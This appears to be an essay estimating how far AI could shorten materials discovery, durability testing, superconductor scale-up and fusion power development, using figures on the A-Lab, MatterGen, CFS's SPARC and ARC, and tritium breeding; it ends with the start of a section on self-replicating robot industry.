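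To estimate how common the problem is, the chemist Johannes Margraf and his colleagues trained a model on crystals with measured structures and applied it to GNoME's stable list, according to a 2025 news feature in Nature. The model classified 80–84% of the entries as disordered in real life. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, accepts that many of them probably are, and says the program's main purpose is to point towards compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson says GNoME helped to guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. These are good reasons to use such a program, and Cheetham and Seshadri also consider the underlying approach sound, but none of this justifies counting the list as 800 years of progress.

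### Making the first few grams

In an **autonomous laboratory**, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of its operation. Models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed the powders, loaded them into one of four furnaces and later moved the product to an X-ray machine. Software inferred from the X-ray pattern what the sample contained. If the target material made up less than half of the sample, another program used the reactions observed so far to propose a better recipe.

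The A-Lab team first reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets, running 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, and the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, replied that the laboratory had made the compounds it claimed without having recipes for them. He added that researchers typically count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

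Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" meant new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four results as inconclusive, leaving 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. The A-Lab therefore showed that robots can make compounds for which they have no recipe, but not that the lab had discovered 41 materials.

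The A-Lab's records also allow a rough estimate, for one kind of experiment, of how much laboratory work better planning could avoid. The lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target, and only 30% of them produced the target. If a better AI had needed only one recipe per target, the same programme would have taken 57 runs and less than three days, so perfect planning would have made this stage about six times faster. In some cases the A-Lab's software already avoided part of this work by recognising reactions from earlier experiments, which let it rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes without testing them.

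Some of the 17 outright failures had nothing to do with planning. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the syntheses. The A-Lab baked each sample for only four hours, and its robots couldn't regrind a half-finished powder and heat it again. When people did this by hand, they made two more of the target compounds. A better robot could do the same, but it couldn't speed up a reaction that needs two days in a furnace, no matter who chose the recipe. In three other cases the calculations were probably wrong about which compound was stable, and one target melted into a glass.

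Building more laboratories would increase the speed much more than perfect planning would. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals. The samples don't depend on one another, so 310 laboratories could finish in a year. But people have made very few of these crystals so far. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts millions of structures that AI has identified as stable with only several hundred that anyone had made.

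Companies are now paying for more laboratories. Cubuk left DeepMind to found Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's creators, who thinks AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026). Another start-up, Lila Sciences, plans, runs and analyses experiments in automated laboratories. The journalist David Rotman, quoted by MIT's materials department (MIT DMSE, 2025), says such companies could cut discovery "from decades to a few years or less" if they succeed. Amazon has announced that it will spend up to $100 million on testing coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials with Lila (Newsroom America, 1 December 2026). These commitments are large, but they have not yet produced a success rate to compare with the A-Lab's 63%.

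Robots also need to learn new procedures. Most autonomous laboratories repeat procedures that specialist engineers have set up, so a new kind of experiment requires more engineering work. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system at the University of Toronto that builds missing robot skills in simulation and then refines them on real equipment. The system ran a 96-sample experiment on quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, in 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans, and the process still included eight hours of heating at 60 °C.

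### Getting the right property

A stable crystal is useful only if it also does something, such as conducting lithium ions or resisting compression. Microsoft's MatterGen is designed to generate crystals with a desired property instead of searching a long list for them. Like an AI image generator, it starts with noise, here a random arrangement of atoms, and removes it step by step until a plausible crystal remains. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023), in *MatterGen*, trained it on about 608,000 calculated structures, then adjusted it with smaller sets of examples labelled with a property. 5,000 labelled examples were enough to steer it towards a chosen resistance to compression. In a DFT check of 1,024 of its structures, 75% lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but only 3% lay below it.

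The team later made one of MatterGen's proposals, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured its resistance to compression at 169 gigapascals. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the X-ray data and found that the sample was essentially a compound that chemists had first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The 1971 compound resists compression slightly better, at 181 gigapascals. Apart from some iron oxides that the MatterGen team had flagged as doubtful, Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the program's public predictions. One bad example is weak evidence about the other predictions, although the team chose this one to make.

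Older methods remain competitive with generative models. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compares four generative techniques with simpler ones, including replacing ions in known compounds. Ion replacement was better at producing new stable materials, though many closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structures and, with enough training data, at producing materials with a target property.

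Stability can even be the wrong thing to aim for. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) uses MatterGen to look for films of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen for computer chips. The useful form of hafnium oxide, whose electrical polarisation can be switched, typically has about 0.05 eV per atom more energy than the most stable form, so a search that kept only crystals on the hull would discard it.

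A material usually needs several properties at once, and they can conflict. GNoME's list includes 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that these compounds contain ions like iodide and telluride, which let lithium through easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltage but usually hold lithium too tightly. Similarly, a project involving Meta predicted that more than 100 porous materials would bind carbon dioxide strongly, but the chemist Berend Smit judged them unsuitable for capturing it from air.

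The clearest laboratory successes since 2024 are small. In September 2025 researchers at MIT reported making generative models follow geometric rules associated with unusual quantum behaviour. According to MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*, they generated millions of candidates and synthesized two. "We just need one really good material," says Mingda Li, one of the researchers. In 2024, according to an article in Northwestern University's magazine Helix, a team chose six targets from an AI's predictions and identified one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025 an international group led from Singapore applied machine learning to the same class of oxides and found two new ones.

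General-purpose language models can now do the computational part of this work by themselves. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked computer chips. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run by calculation. Across all seven models, only one discovery had a plausible synthesis route. MIT's *Making materials* (2026) presents a program that addresses this problem by suggesting synthesis routes, and newer models will probably do better. None of these projects reports a material in commercial use.

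MIT has asked for the withdrawal of a November 2024 preprint that had seemed to give direct evidence of how much AI helps materials scientists. The preprint described an AI tool at a large company with about a thousand of these scientists, and *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* gives its headline result as a 44% increase in materials discovered. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university states that it has "no confidence" in the data or in the truth of the research. The author, a doctoral student, had left MIT by then. Forecasts should not rely on the 44% figure. Even a genuine figure of this kind would be hard to interpret, since a company can discover many more compounds without selling any more products.

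### Showing that it lasts

A solar panel or a power cable has to work for decades, and nobody can wait that long for a test result. Engineers therefore make samples age faster, usually by heating them. If one chemical reaction causes the damage, the Arrhenius formula gives the speedup:

speedup = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*E* is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures of normal use and of the test, in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, heating a sample from 25 °C (298 K) to 85 °C (358 K) speeds up ageing about 96 times. A 95-day test then produces as much ageing as 25 years of use.

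The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the speedup is only 26, and the same 95 days represent less than seven years. Engineers find the value by testing samples at several temperatures and comparing how fast they fail. The cooler tests are slow, and at 65 °C and 0.7 eV it takes a year to reproduce 25 years of ageing.

Hotter tests are quicker but less trustworthy. By the formula, a week at about 132 °C equals 25 years at room temperature. But many plastics soften at such temperatures, and water that would have corroded a cool sample evaporates. The sample may then fail in a way it never would in use, or survive only because the test removed what would have damaged it. The formula holds only if heat causes the same failure as normal use, and many failures have other causes. Metal joints crack after warming and cooling thousands of times. Moisture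 and light damage perovskite solar cells, and neutrons damage the inside of a fusion reactor.

AI can shorten this stage. It could detect slight changes in a sample long before it fails and work out their cause, so a short test would reveal more. A thousand materials can also age side by side in the same three months, so a bad first choice doesn't have to add another three. And some products don't need a 25-year guarantee. In a fast-growing economy where robots are expected to be replaced after two years, manufacturers could use a material after a few weeks of testing and accept some failures. This wouldn't be sensible for a bridge or a reactor vessel, where a failure could kill people or stop the whole plant.

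### From a new compound to kilometres of tape

A recipe that works for a gram of material often fails for a tonne, which is a million times as much. One reason is that the time heat takes to reach the middle of a solid or a bed of powder grows with the square of the thickness. A bed ten times as thick takes a hundred times as long to heat through, so the outside may be overdone before the inside has reacted. Manufacturers also have to use cheaper, less pure ingredients and get the same result every day.

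High-temperature superconductors show how long this can take. These ceramics must be kept very cold to carry electricity without resistance, but not nearly as cold as older superconductors. Fusion companies want them for powerful magnets.

| Year | Step | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM in Zurich find a copper oxide that superconducts at about 35 K | Ideas and quick experiments |
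| 1987 | Paul Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and colleagues reach 93 K with a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, so cheap liquid nitrogen is cold enough to cool it | Quick experiments |
| 1988 | IBM researchers show that current passes poorly between crystal grains that point in different directions | Experiments and analysis |
| 1991–1996 | Groups in Japan and the United States learn to grow well-aligned crystals on short metal strips | Invention and process tests |
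| 2008 | The American company SuperPower makes single pieces of tape longer than a kilometre | Process tests and machine building |
| 2021 | MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems test a 20-tesla magnet containing about 270 kilometres of tape | Factory production and magnet building |

Within about a year of the first publication, researchers had nearly tripled the operating temperature by mixing and baking powders. Making a usable tape was harder, because the ceramic is brittle and carries a large current only if its grains line up to within a few degrees along the tape's whole length. Manufacturers solved this by coating a flexible metal strip with several thin layers. The first layers make the superconductor's crystals grow in the same direction. Manufacturers did this without an agreed theory of why these compounds superconduct.

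It took 35 years to get from the first compound to the magnet. Researchers spent most of the first ten finding the compound, understanding the problem with the grains and inventing ways round it. If AI had supplied all those ideas immediately and researchers had confirmed them on short samples within a year, the whole path would still have taken 26 years, about a quarter less.

The other 25 years could have been much shorter too. At an illustrative coating speed of 50 metres an hour, a kilometre of tape takes 20 hours per layer, so one machine could make a hundred full-length trials of a layer in 12 weeks, and several machines could work in parallel. Much of the time went on designing and improving those machines, raising money and waiting for customers. Few buyers wanted hundreds of kilometres of tape before the fusion companies appeared. Many manufacturers had also spent the 1990s on an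 earlier kind of superconducting wire that needed a lot of silver, and better advice might have spared them some of that work.

A well-funded effort with excellent AI might have needed a year to make short samples, a year for each of three generations of coating machine, and a year to build a factory. These are guesses, but they add up to five years, a seventh of the time it actually took. Four of those years would be spent building and adjusting machinery, so reducing the total to months would require building the machines much faster.

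## Fusion power: which steps AI could shorten

Superconducting tape gave fusion companies strong magnets, but none has yet shown that its machine can produce more energy than it uses. AI already helps with the physics, much of which is calculation and control. Most of the remaining work is making large components, running them until something breaks, and building better ones. Judging by the Manhattan Project, a wartime-scale effort guided by excellent AI might produce the first fusion electricity in about three years and a dependable plant in five or six. It would be very unlikely to achieve either in months.

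### From hot fuel to net electricity

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most companies plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron and releases 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. The neutron carries away about 80% of that energy. A thick layer around the plasma, called the blanket, would absorb the neutrons, and the resulting heat would drive a turbine.

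Nuclei repel one another, so they join only if they collide very fast. The fuel must reach more than 100 million °C, where it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compared two ways of holding it together. Lasers can crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns before it flies apart. Magnets can hold a much thinner plasma for far longer, usually in a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak.

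Both approaches have to satisfy the Lawson criterion, which Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain in detail. It concerns the plasma's density *n*, its temperature *T* and its confinement time τ, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. A plasma in a magnetic field can keep itself hot without outside help if

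*n* × *T* × τ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

A typical tokamak plasma has about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer particles than air. At 15 keV, or about 170 million °C, it would need to be confined for two seconds. A denser plasma needs less time. But in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn anyone reading claims about this product that neither density nor time can make up for a temperature that is too low.

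Physicists measure success by the plasma gain, *Q*, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma from outside. The helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and stay in the plasma, so they heat it as much as the outside source does at *Q* = 5 and twice as much at *Q* = 10.

A power plant needs a *Q* well above 1, because heaters waste electricity and turbines waste heat. Suppose the heaters deliver half the electricity they use to the plasma as heat, and the turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity. For each megawatt of heating, the plant uses 2 megawatts of electricity and generates 0.4 × (*Q* + 1) megawatts. It breaks even at *Q* = 4, but needs a higher *Q* to run the pumps and refrigerators too.

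Only one facility has passed *Q* = 1, and it still uses far more electricity than the fusion energy it releases. On 7 April 2025 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's giant laser, released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a record gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). But Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* puts the electricity for each shot at about 300 megajoules, and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives 422 megajoules for the 2022 shot that first passed *Q* = 1. On these figures, the record shot released only 2–3% as much energy as the lasers took from the grid. A laser power plant would also have to mass-produce its fuel capsules and fire continually.

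No tokamak has reached a gain (*Q*) of 1. The European machine JET came closest, reaching about 0.67 in 1997. In 2023 it produced 69 megajoules in a single experiment, with a gain of 0.37.

### What the companies promise

Fusion companies raised a record $4.5 billion in a year, bringing their total to $14.2 billion, according to an industry survey of 56 companies described in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). The largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), has raised $4 billion. In Massachusetts, it is assembling SPARC, a tokamak designed to exceed *Q* = 10. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) gives SPARC's expected fusion power as 50–100 megawatts, but CFS now expects about 140.

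In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August 2026 post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". In 2021 CFS hoped to reach net energy by 2025. Its engineers have tested 13 of the large magnets that will surround the plasma, and all perform about the same. The tests are good evidence about the magnets, which were the main worry of physicists who reviewed the early plans, but SPARC has not yet made a plasma.

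Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a power plant in Virginia that it expects to connect to the grid in the early 2030s. Its *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* summarises five peer-reviewed papers on the design. ARC would produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and 400 megawatts of net electricity, in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses. Alex Creely, who leads ARC's conceptual design, says nothing in the physics "needs a leap of faith to believe".

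*Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) predicts that ARC would produce 900 to 1,300 megawatts of fusion power. With the planned 21.5 megawatts of heating, *Q* would be between 42 and 60, easily enough for a power plant. The more detailed models generally predict less power than the simple ones, which is a reason to expect the lower end. The five physics papers leave out most of the engineering, and many of the doubts concern engineering.

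Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international ITER project, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. The engineer Mohamed Abdou warns that a failure inside the plasma chamber could stop a plant for months. Cowley's and CFS's dates for the first electricity differ by only about five years, much less than the gap between a first plant and one that a utility would buy.

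Helion Energy, in Washington State, made the boldest promise, to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity in 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company now promises only "initial operations" that year. Its public affairs director told a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion has also weakened the goal for Polaris, its current prototype, from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity.

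Two physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and Karl Lackner concluded that the fuel nuclei probably couldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy from the plasma far more efficiently than past machines did, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company has published no peer-reviewed demonstration of how its reactor works, according to Paleja (2026), in *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*. Investors are still backing Helion, which added $35 million to its latest funding round a week after Neuhauser's article, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*.

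### What AI already does

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne put an AI program in control of a small tokamak called TCV. A tokamak's control system adjusts the magnet coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in place, and engineers usually design several separate controllers for this. DeepMind's program learned by trial and error in a simulator to run all 19 coils at once. It then held real plasmas in various shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at the same time. An improved version was up to 65% more accurate in simulations and learned new tasks at least three times as fast.

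In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict and avoid tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, letting heat escape. On the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, the program forecast these instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoided them by adjusting the heating beams and the plasma's shape.

The clearest gains of 2025 were in calculation. Researchers at Princeton, CFS and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a program called HEAT-ML to find which parts of SPARC's exhaust region lie in the shadow of other parts and so escape the most intense heat. It cut a 30-minute calculation to a few milliseconds. Livermore researchers published a model that combined simulations with data from earlier NIF shots. Before the successful shot of December 2022, they had used it to estimate that the chance of passing *Q* = 1 was over 70%.

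AI agents now also do some of the design work. Livermore's 2026 report describes an agent that was given a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in ordinary language. The agent wrote the input for a physics program and ran thousands of simulations to produce a new capsule design. Livermore reports no measured improvement in fusion energy from this design. The laboratory has also given its staff an AI tool for searching 98,000 records of equipment faults, which may help more in the short run because a broken laser produces no data.

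Better theory will help too. Tokamak plasmas suddenly hold heat much better once the heating power passes a threshold. Physicists discovered this in 1982 but couldn't reliably calculate the threshold until this year, when a group in Lausanne published a model, described in Lee (2026), *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*. Thousands of AI physicists might have found the model decades earlier. But the experiments didn't have to wait for the theory, because operators could turn up the heating until the plasma crossed the threshold. The model is most useful for machines that don't exist yet, though even SPARC has a planned route to *Q* = 1 that stays below the threshold.

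The history of laser fusion suggests how far calculation can go without experiments. When John Nuckolls of Livermore first worked on the idea about sixty years ago, he predicted that 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. NIF needed 2 million. Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation. Today's programs would have come much closer, but much of their accuracy comes from decades of disappointing shots.

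NIF's record gain also came from an existing design, which had previously achieved a gain of 2.4. Livermore attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. AI could help find flaws in a capsule, but someone would still have to make a better one.

In some cases, engineers have avoided the problem that AI could solve. CFS expects ARC to run in a regime where tearing instabilities are rare. It is also designing the machine to survive about one disruption (a sudden collapse of the plasma) a day. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) lists melted walls and strong magnetic forces among the dangers of disruptions. A perfect AI controller would reduce wear on the machine, but CFS is proceeding without one.

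### Steps that need matter and time

CFS started in 2018, published SPARC's physics in 2020, tested its first large magnet in 2021 and was still assembling SPARC in August 2026. If AI had finished the physics on the first day, it would have saved at most two of those eight years, and probably less, since engineers were developing the magnet at the same time. AI could have saved more time by helping with the engineering, for instance by finding two parts that wouldn't fit together before anyone cut the metal.

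More money can speed up magnet production. Ten production lines can make ten times as many magnets as one, although each line needs machinery, tape and trained workers or robots. Licensing is quicker than one might expect for a nuclear plant, because US regulators treat fusion plants like particle accelerators instead of fission reactors. Helion received its two state licences in June 2026 (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). It needed them to start on the generator building, but had already finished the assembly and office buildings.

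Work on neutron damage is much harder to speed up. If ARC's plasma is as elongated as SPARC's, neutrons will carry about 880 megawatts through a wall of roughly 300 square metres, or about 3 megawatts per square metre. At that intensity, neutrons knock each atom in a steel wall out of place about 30 times a year. Most of the atoms settle back, but the remaining defects make the steel swell and turn brittle, and nuclear reactions create helium bubbles in it.

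Engineers have no good way to age steel like this in advance. Ion beams can displace as many atoms within days, but only in a layer a few thousandths of a millimetre deep. Fission reactors can expose larger samples, but their neutrons have less energy and usually produce much less helium. A test at ARC's neutron intensity would take a year to cause a year's damage. Stronger neutron sources could test small samples faster, but engineers would have to build them first. AI could choose the best alloys to test and learn more from each sample, so a programme might need one round of tests instead of three.

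CFS avoids some of the wait by making ARC's vacuum vessel replaceable. The company can start with a steel that lasts only a year or two and test it in the plant itself. This makes sense if replacing the vessel takes weeks, but much less sense if it takes months, as Abdou fears.

### What a crash programme could save

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of how fast people can develop a new nuclear technology when money hardly matters.

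| Date | Stage | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin | – |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first nuclear reactor in Chicago | 48 |
| October 1943 | Workers start building the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium | 10 |
| September 1944 | The B Reactor starts up | 11 |
| February 1945 | The first Hanford plutonium reaches the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos | 5 |
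| July 1945 | The first bomb explodes in New Mexico | 5 |

The Manhattan Project took 31 months to get from the first reactor to the first bomb. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost around $2 billion. That is more than $30 billion in today's money, over twice what fusion companies have raised. Its managers paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because they didn't know which would work. They started building the B Reactor a month before a much smaller pilot reactor in Tennessee first ran.

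Faster thinking would have saved little time after 1942. The designers of the uranium bomb finished in February 1945 and then waited until July for enough uranium. But foresight did prevent one long delay. The B Reactor shut itself down within a day of starting at high power because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had added space for about a third more fuel tubes than the physicists originally wanted, and filling these solved the problem. A good AI might foresee many such problems, and each warning could save months of rebuilding.

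No tokamak has yet passed *Q* = 1, the equivalent of fission's first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. If SPARC does so in mid-2027 and a programme as fast as the Manhattan Project follows, the first plant would run in early 2030. That would be perhaps two years ahead of CFS's schedule and about eight years ahead of Cowley's.

A rough timeline for a programme starting today gives a similar answer. AI and engineers might need six months to settle a design and order the parts. Making the magnets and building the plant might take two years, and getting it to work another six months. After those three years, the operators would have to run the plant, find out what fails and replace it. If that took two rounds of a year or more each, instead of the decade of testing that Cowley expects, the total would be five or six years. These figures are guesses, but only the first six months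 and part of the repairs depend mainly on thinking.

The comparison probably makes fusion look easier than it is. The B Reactor was a stack of graphite cooled by river water running through aluminium tubes, and it didn't generate electricity. ARC needs magnets colder than liquid nitrogen within a few metres of a plasma at 150 million °C, and it has to run for years at a price somebody will pay. The Manhattan Project is also famous because it succeeded. The United States then spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew.

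### How long one plant takes to fuel another

A successful first plant couldn't immediately be followed by a thousand more, because they would all need tritium, a form of hydrogen that has a half-life of 12.3 years and is very rare in nature. *Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets* (2022) notes that current supplies could not keep several pilot plants running. Plants would therefore have to breed tritium by letting neutrons strike lithium in the blanket.

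A plant burns 56 kilograms of tritium for each gigawatt-year of fusion power. One gigawatt-year is 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, and each reaction releases 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules and uses one tritium nucleus weighing 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. ARC would burn about 62 kilograms in a year of continuous running.

The breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei that the blanket produces for each one the plasma burns. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) explains that it must exceed 1 by enough to cover losses and decay, build up a reserve and supply new plants. Engineers commonly aim for 1.1. Each reaction releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium, so blankets also contain materials such as beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck.

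A new plant also needs some tritium to start with. In a model of an ARC-class plant in *Physics-informed tritium fuel cycle modelling workflow for fusion reactors* (2026), the stored tritium shrinks for about ten days, until enough bred tritium arrives from the blanket, and then grows. The time one plant takes to supply a second is then

time in years = *I* / [56 × *P* × *a* × (*B* − *B*₀)]

*I* is the start-up stock in kilograms, *P* the fusion power in gigawatts and *a* the fraction of the time the plant runs. *B* is the breeding ratio, and *B*₀ is the ratio at which the plant only just supplies itself. *MANTA* (2024), a design for a pilot plant, has a *B*₀ of 1.02. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a small reactor for ships and remote sites, needs a start-up stock of 0.426 grams per megawatt of fusion power. With the same stock per megawatt, an ARC-sized plant would need 0.47 kilograms. The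 table is for an ARC-sized plant that runs 80% of the time, and includes two larger start-up stocks for comparison.

| Breeding ratio | Start-up stock 0.47 kg | Start-up stock 1 kg | Start-up stock 3 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.8 months | 8.1 months | 24 months |
| 1.10 | 1.4 months | 3.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 1.15 | 0.9 months | 1.9 months | 5.6 months |

Published designs fall within this range. Yinsen's calculated doubling time is 68.8 days. MANTA needs 440 grams of tritium to start and has a predicted breeding ratio of 1.15. Its designers expect it to produce enough surplus tritium to start another plant every six months, but the formula gives only two months for its 450 megawatts of fusion power. The formula leaves out delays in processing the fuel, so the times in the table are probably too short.

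The start-up stock of tritium matters as much as the breeding ratio, and it depends on how quickly the plant can recycle unburned fuel. Only a few per cent of the tritium that enters a plasma burns before the pumps remove it, and the plant has to separate the rest and send it back. The longer this takes, the more tritium sits in pipes and tanks. *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle* (Meschini and Moscheni, 2026) finds that designers have underestimated this amount. Tokamaks puff in gas at the edge of the plasma to protect the walls, and this takes about ten times as much fuel as the hot core does. Using mostly deuterium for the gas would solve the problem but reduce fusion power by around 10%.

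*The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, cites calculations by Mohamed Sawan and Abdou that a plant burning only 1% of its tritium on each pass would need a breeding ratio of 2.6 to double its stock in a year, far beyond any of these designs. Newer designs do better because they assume much faster recycling, which nobody has shown at the scale of a power plant. AI could help a great deal here by finding ideas that replace a lot of machinery. *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) calculates that one such idea, aligning the spins of the fuel nuclei, could cut an ARC-like plant's minimum start-up stock to around 100 grams, if it works.

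The same 2009 review assumed a world stock of 27 kilograms of tritium in 2025, enough to start nine ARC-sized plants at 3 kilograms each. Meeting the world's average electricity use of about 3,500 gigawatts would take 8,750 such plants, which is ten doublings from nine. With a breeding ratio of 1.10 and 9.1 months per doubling, there would be enough tritium to start them all after seven and a half years. If each plant needed only 1 kilogram, it would take about two years. Tritium therefore rules out a worldwide switch to fusion within weeks, but over a decade, building thousands of plants looks like the harder problem.

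Some companies want to avoid tritium as a fuel. Helion plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which releases most of its energy as charged particles instead of neutrons. Helium-3 is scarce, so Helion intends to make it by fusing deuterium with itself, which also produces neutrons and some tritium. TAE Technologies hopes to fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron, both of which are plentiful. The reaction itself produces no neutrons, but it needs a plasma at over a billion degrees. These fuels would remove much of the tritium and neutron problem but make the physics much harder. AI might make them the better choice, since it can help more with physics than with testing steel.

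### What a working reactor would change

A dependable fusion reactor would provide power at night and in winter without large batteries, from a small site and with very little fuel. It could also power ships or isolated mines. Electricity still wouldn't be almost free, because most of the plant would be conventional equipment. ARC would need steam turbines, generators, transformers and power lines much like those of a coal plant, plus a way to get rid of roughly 700 megawatts of waste heat. Even if AI produced a perfect reactor design and it were free, the buyer would still have to pay for this equipment and wait for it.

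The wait matters especially for an industrial explosion. Damon Binder, who designed the robot-built solar power system that Epoch AI cites, argues that large plants are at a disadvantage because they take a long time to build. The money, materials and robots that go into a plant produce nothing until it opens.

Suppose a fusion plant could produce enough in a year to replace everything used to build it, and its owners used all its output to build more plants. If construction took no time, the number of plants would double every eight months. If each plant took four years to build and needed all its inputs at the start, the doubling time would be 2.3 years. Even if a plant could replace those inputs in a month instead of a year, the doubling time would only fall to about one year. Under these assumptions, shortening construction from four years to six months would help about as much as making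 the reactor twelve times as productive. Robots would have to do most of the building to make construction that fast.

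## Robots that build robots

Robots could speed up the construction of fusion plants, or of anything else, only if there were enough of them. People still do most of the work of making robots. An industrial explosion would require robots to do all of it, including the mining, machining and factory building behind it, and today's robots are a long way from that. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, estimates that once robots can do all the physical work, their number might double in about a year. Several of the note's calculations need correcting, but this estimate still holds.

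### From directed workers to automatic factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and the AI would give moment-to-moment advice while redesigning how the whole factory runs. This needs no new hardware, so it could start early. Robots then gradually replace the workers, until whole networks of factories run without people. The machines in a network would together make all the parts for more machines, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most equipment suits human bodies. The last stage is nanotechnology, which Davidson and Hadshar expect because smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

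They think the industrial explosion will start after the intelligence explosion because desk work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research involves fewer kinds of task, and documents and screen recordings provide plenty of training data for it, while nobody has comparable records of the hand movements in jobs like plumbing.

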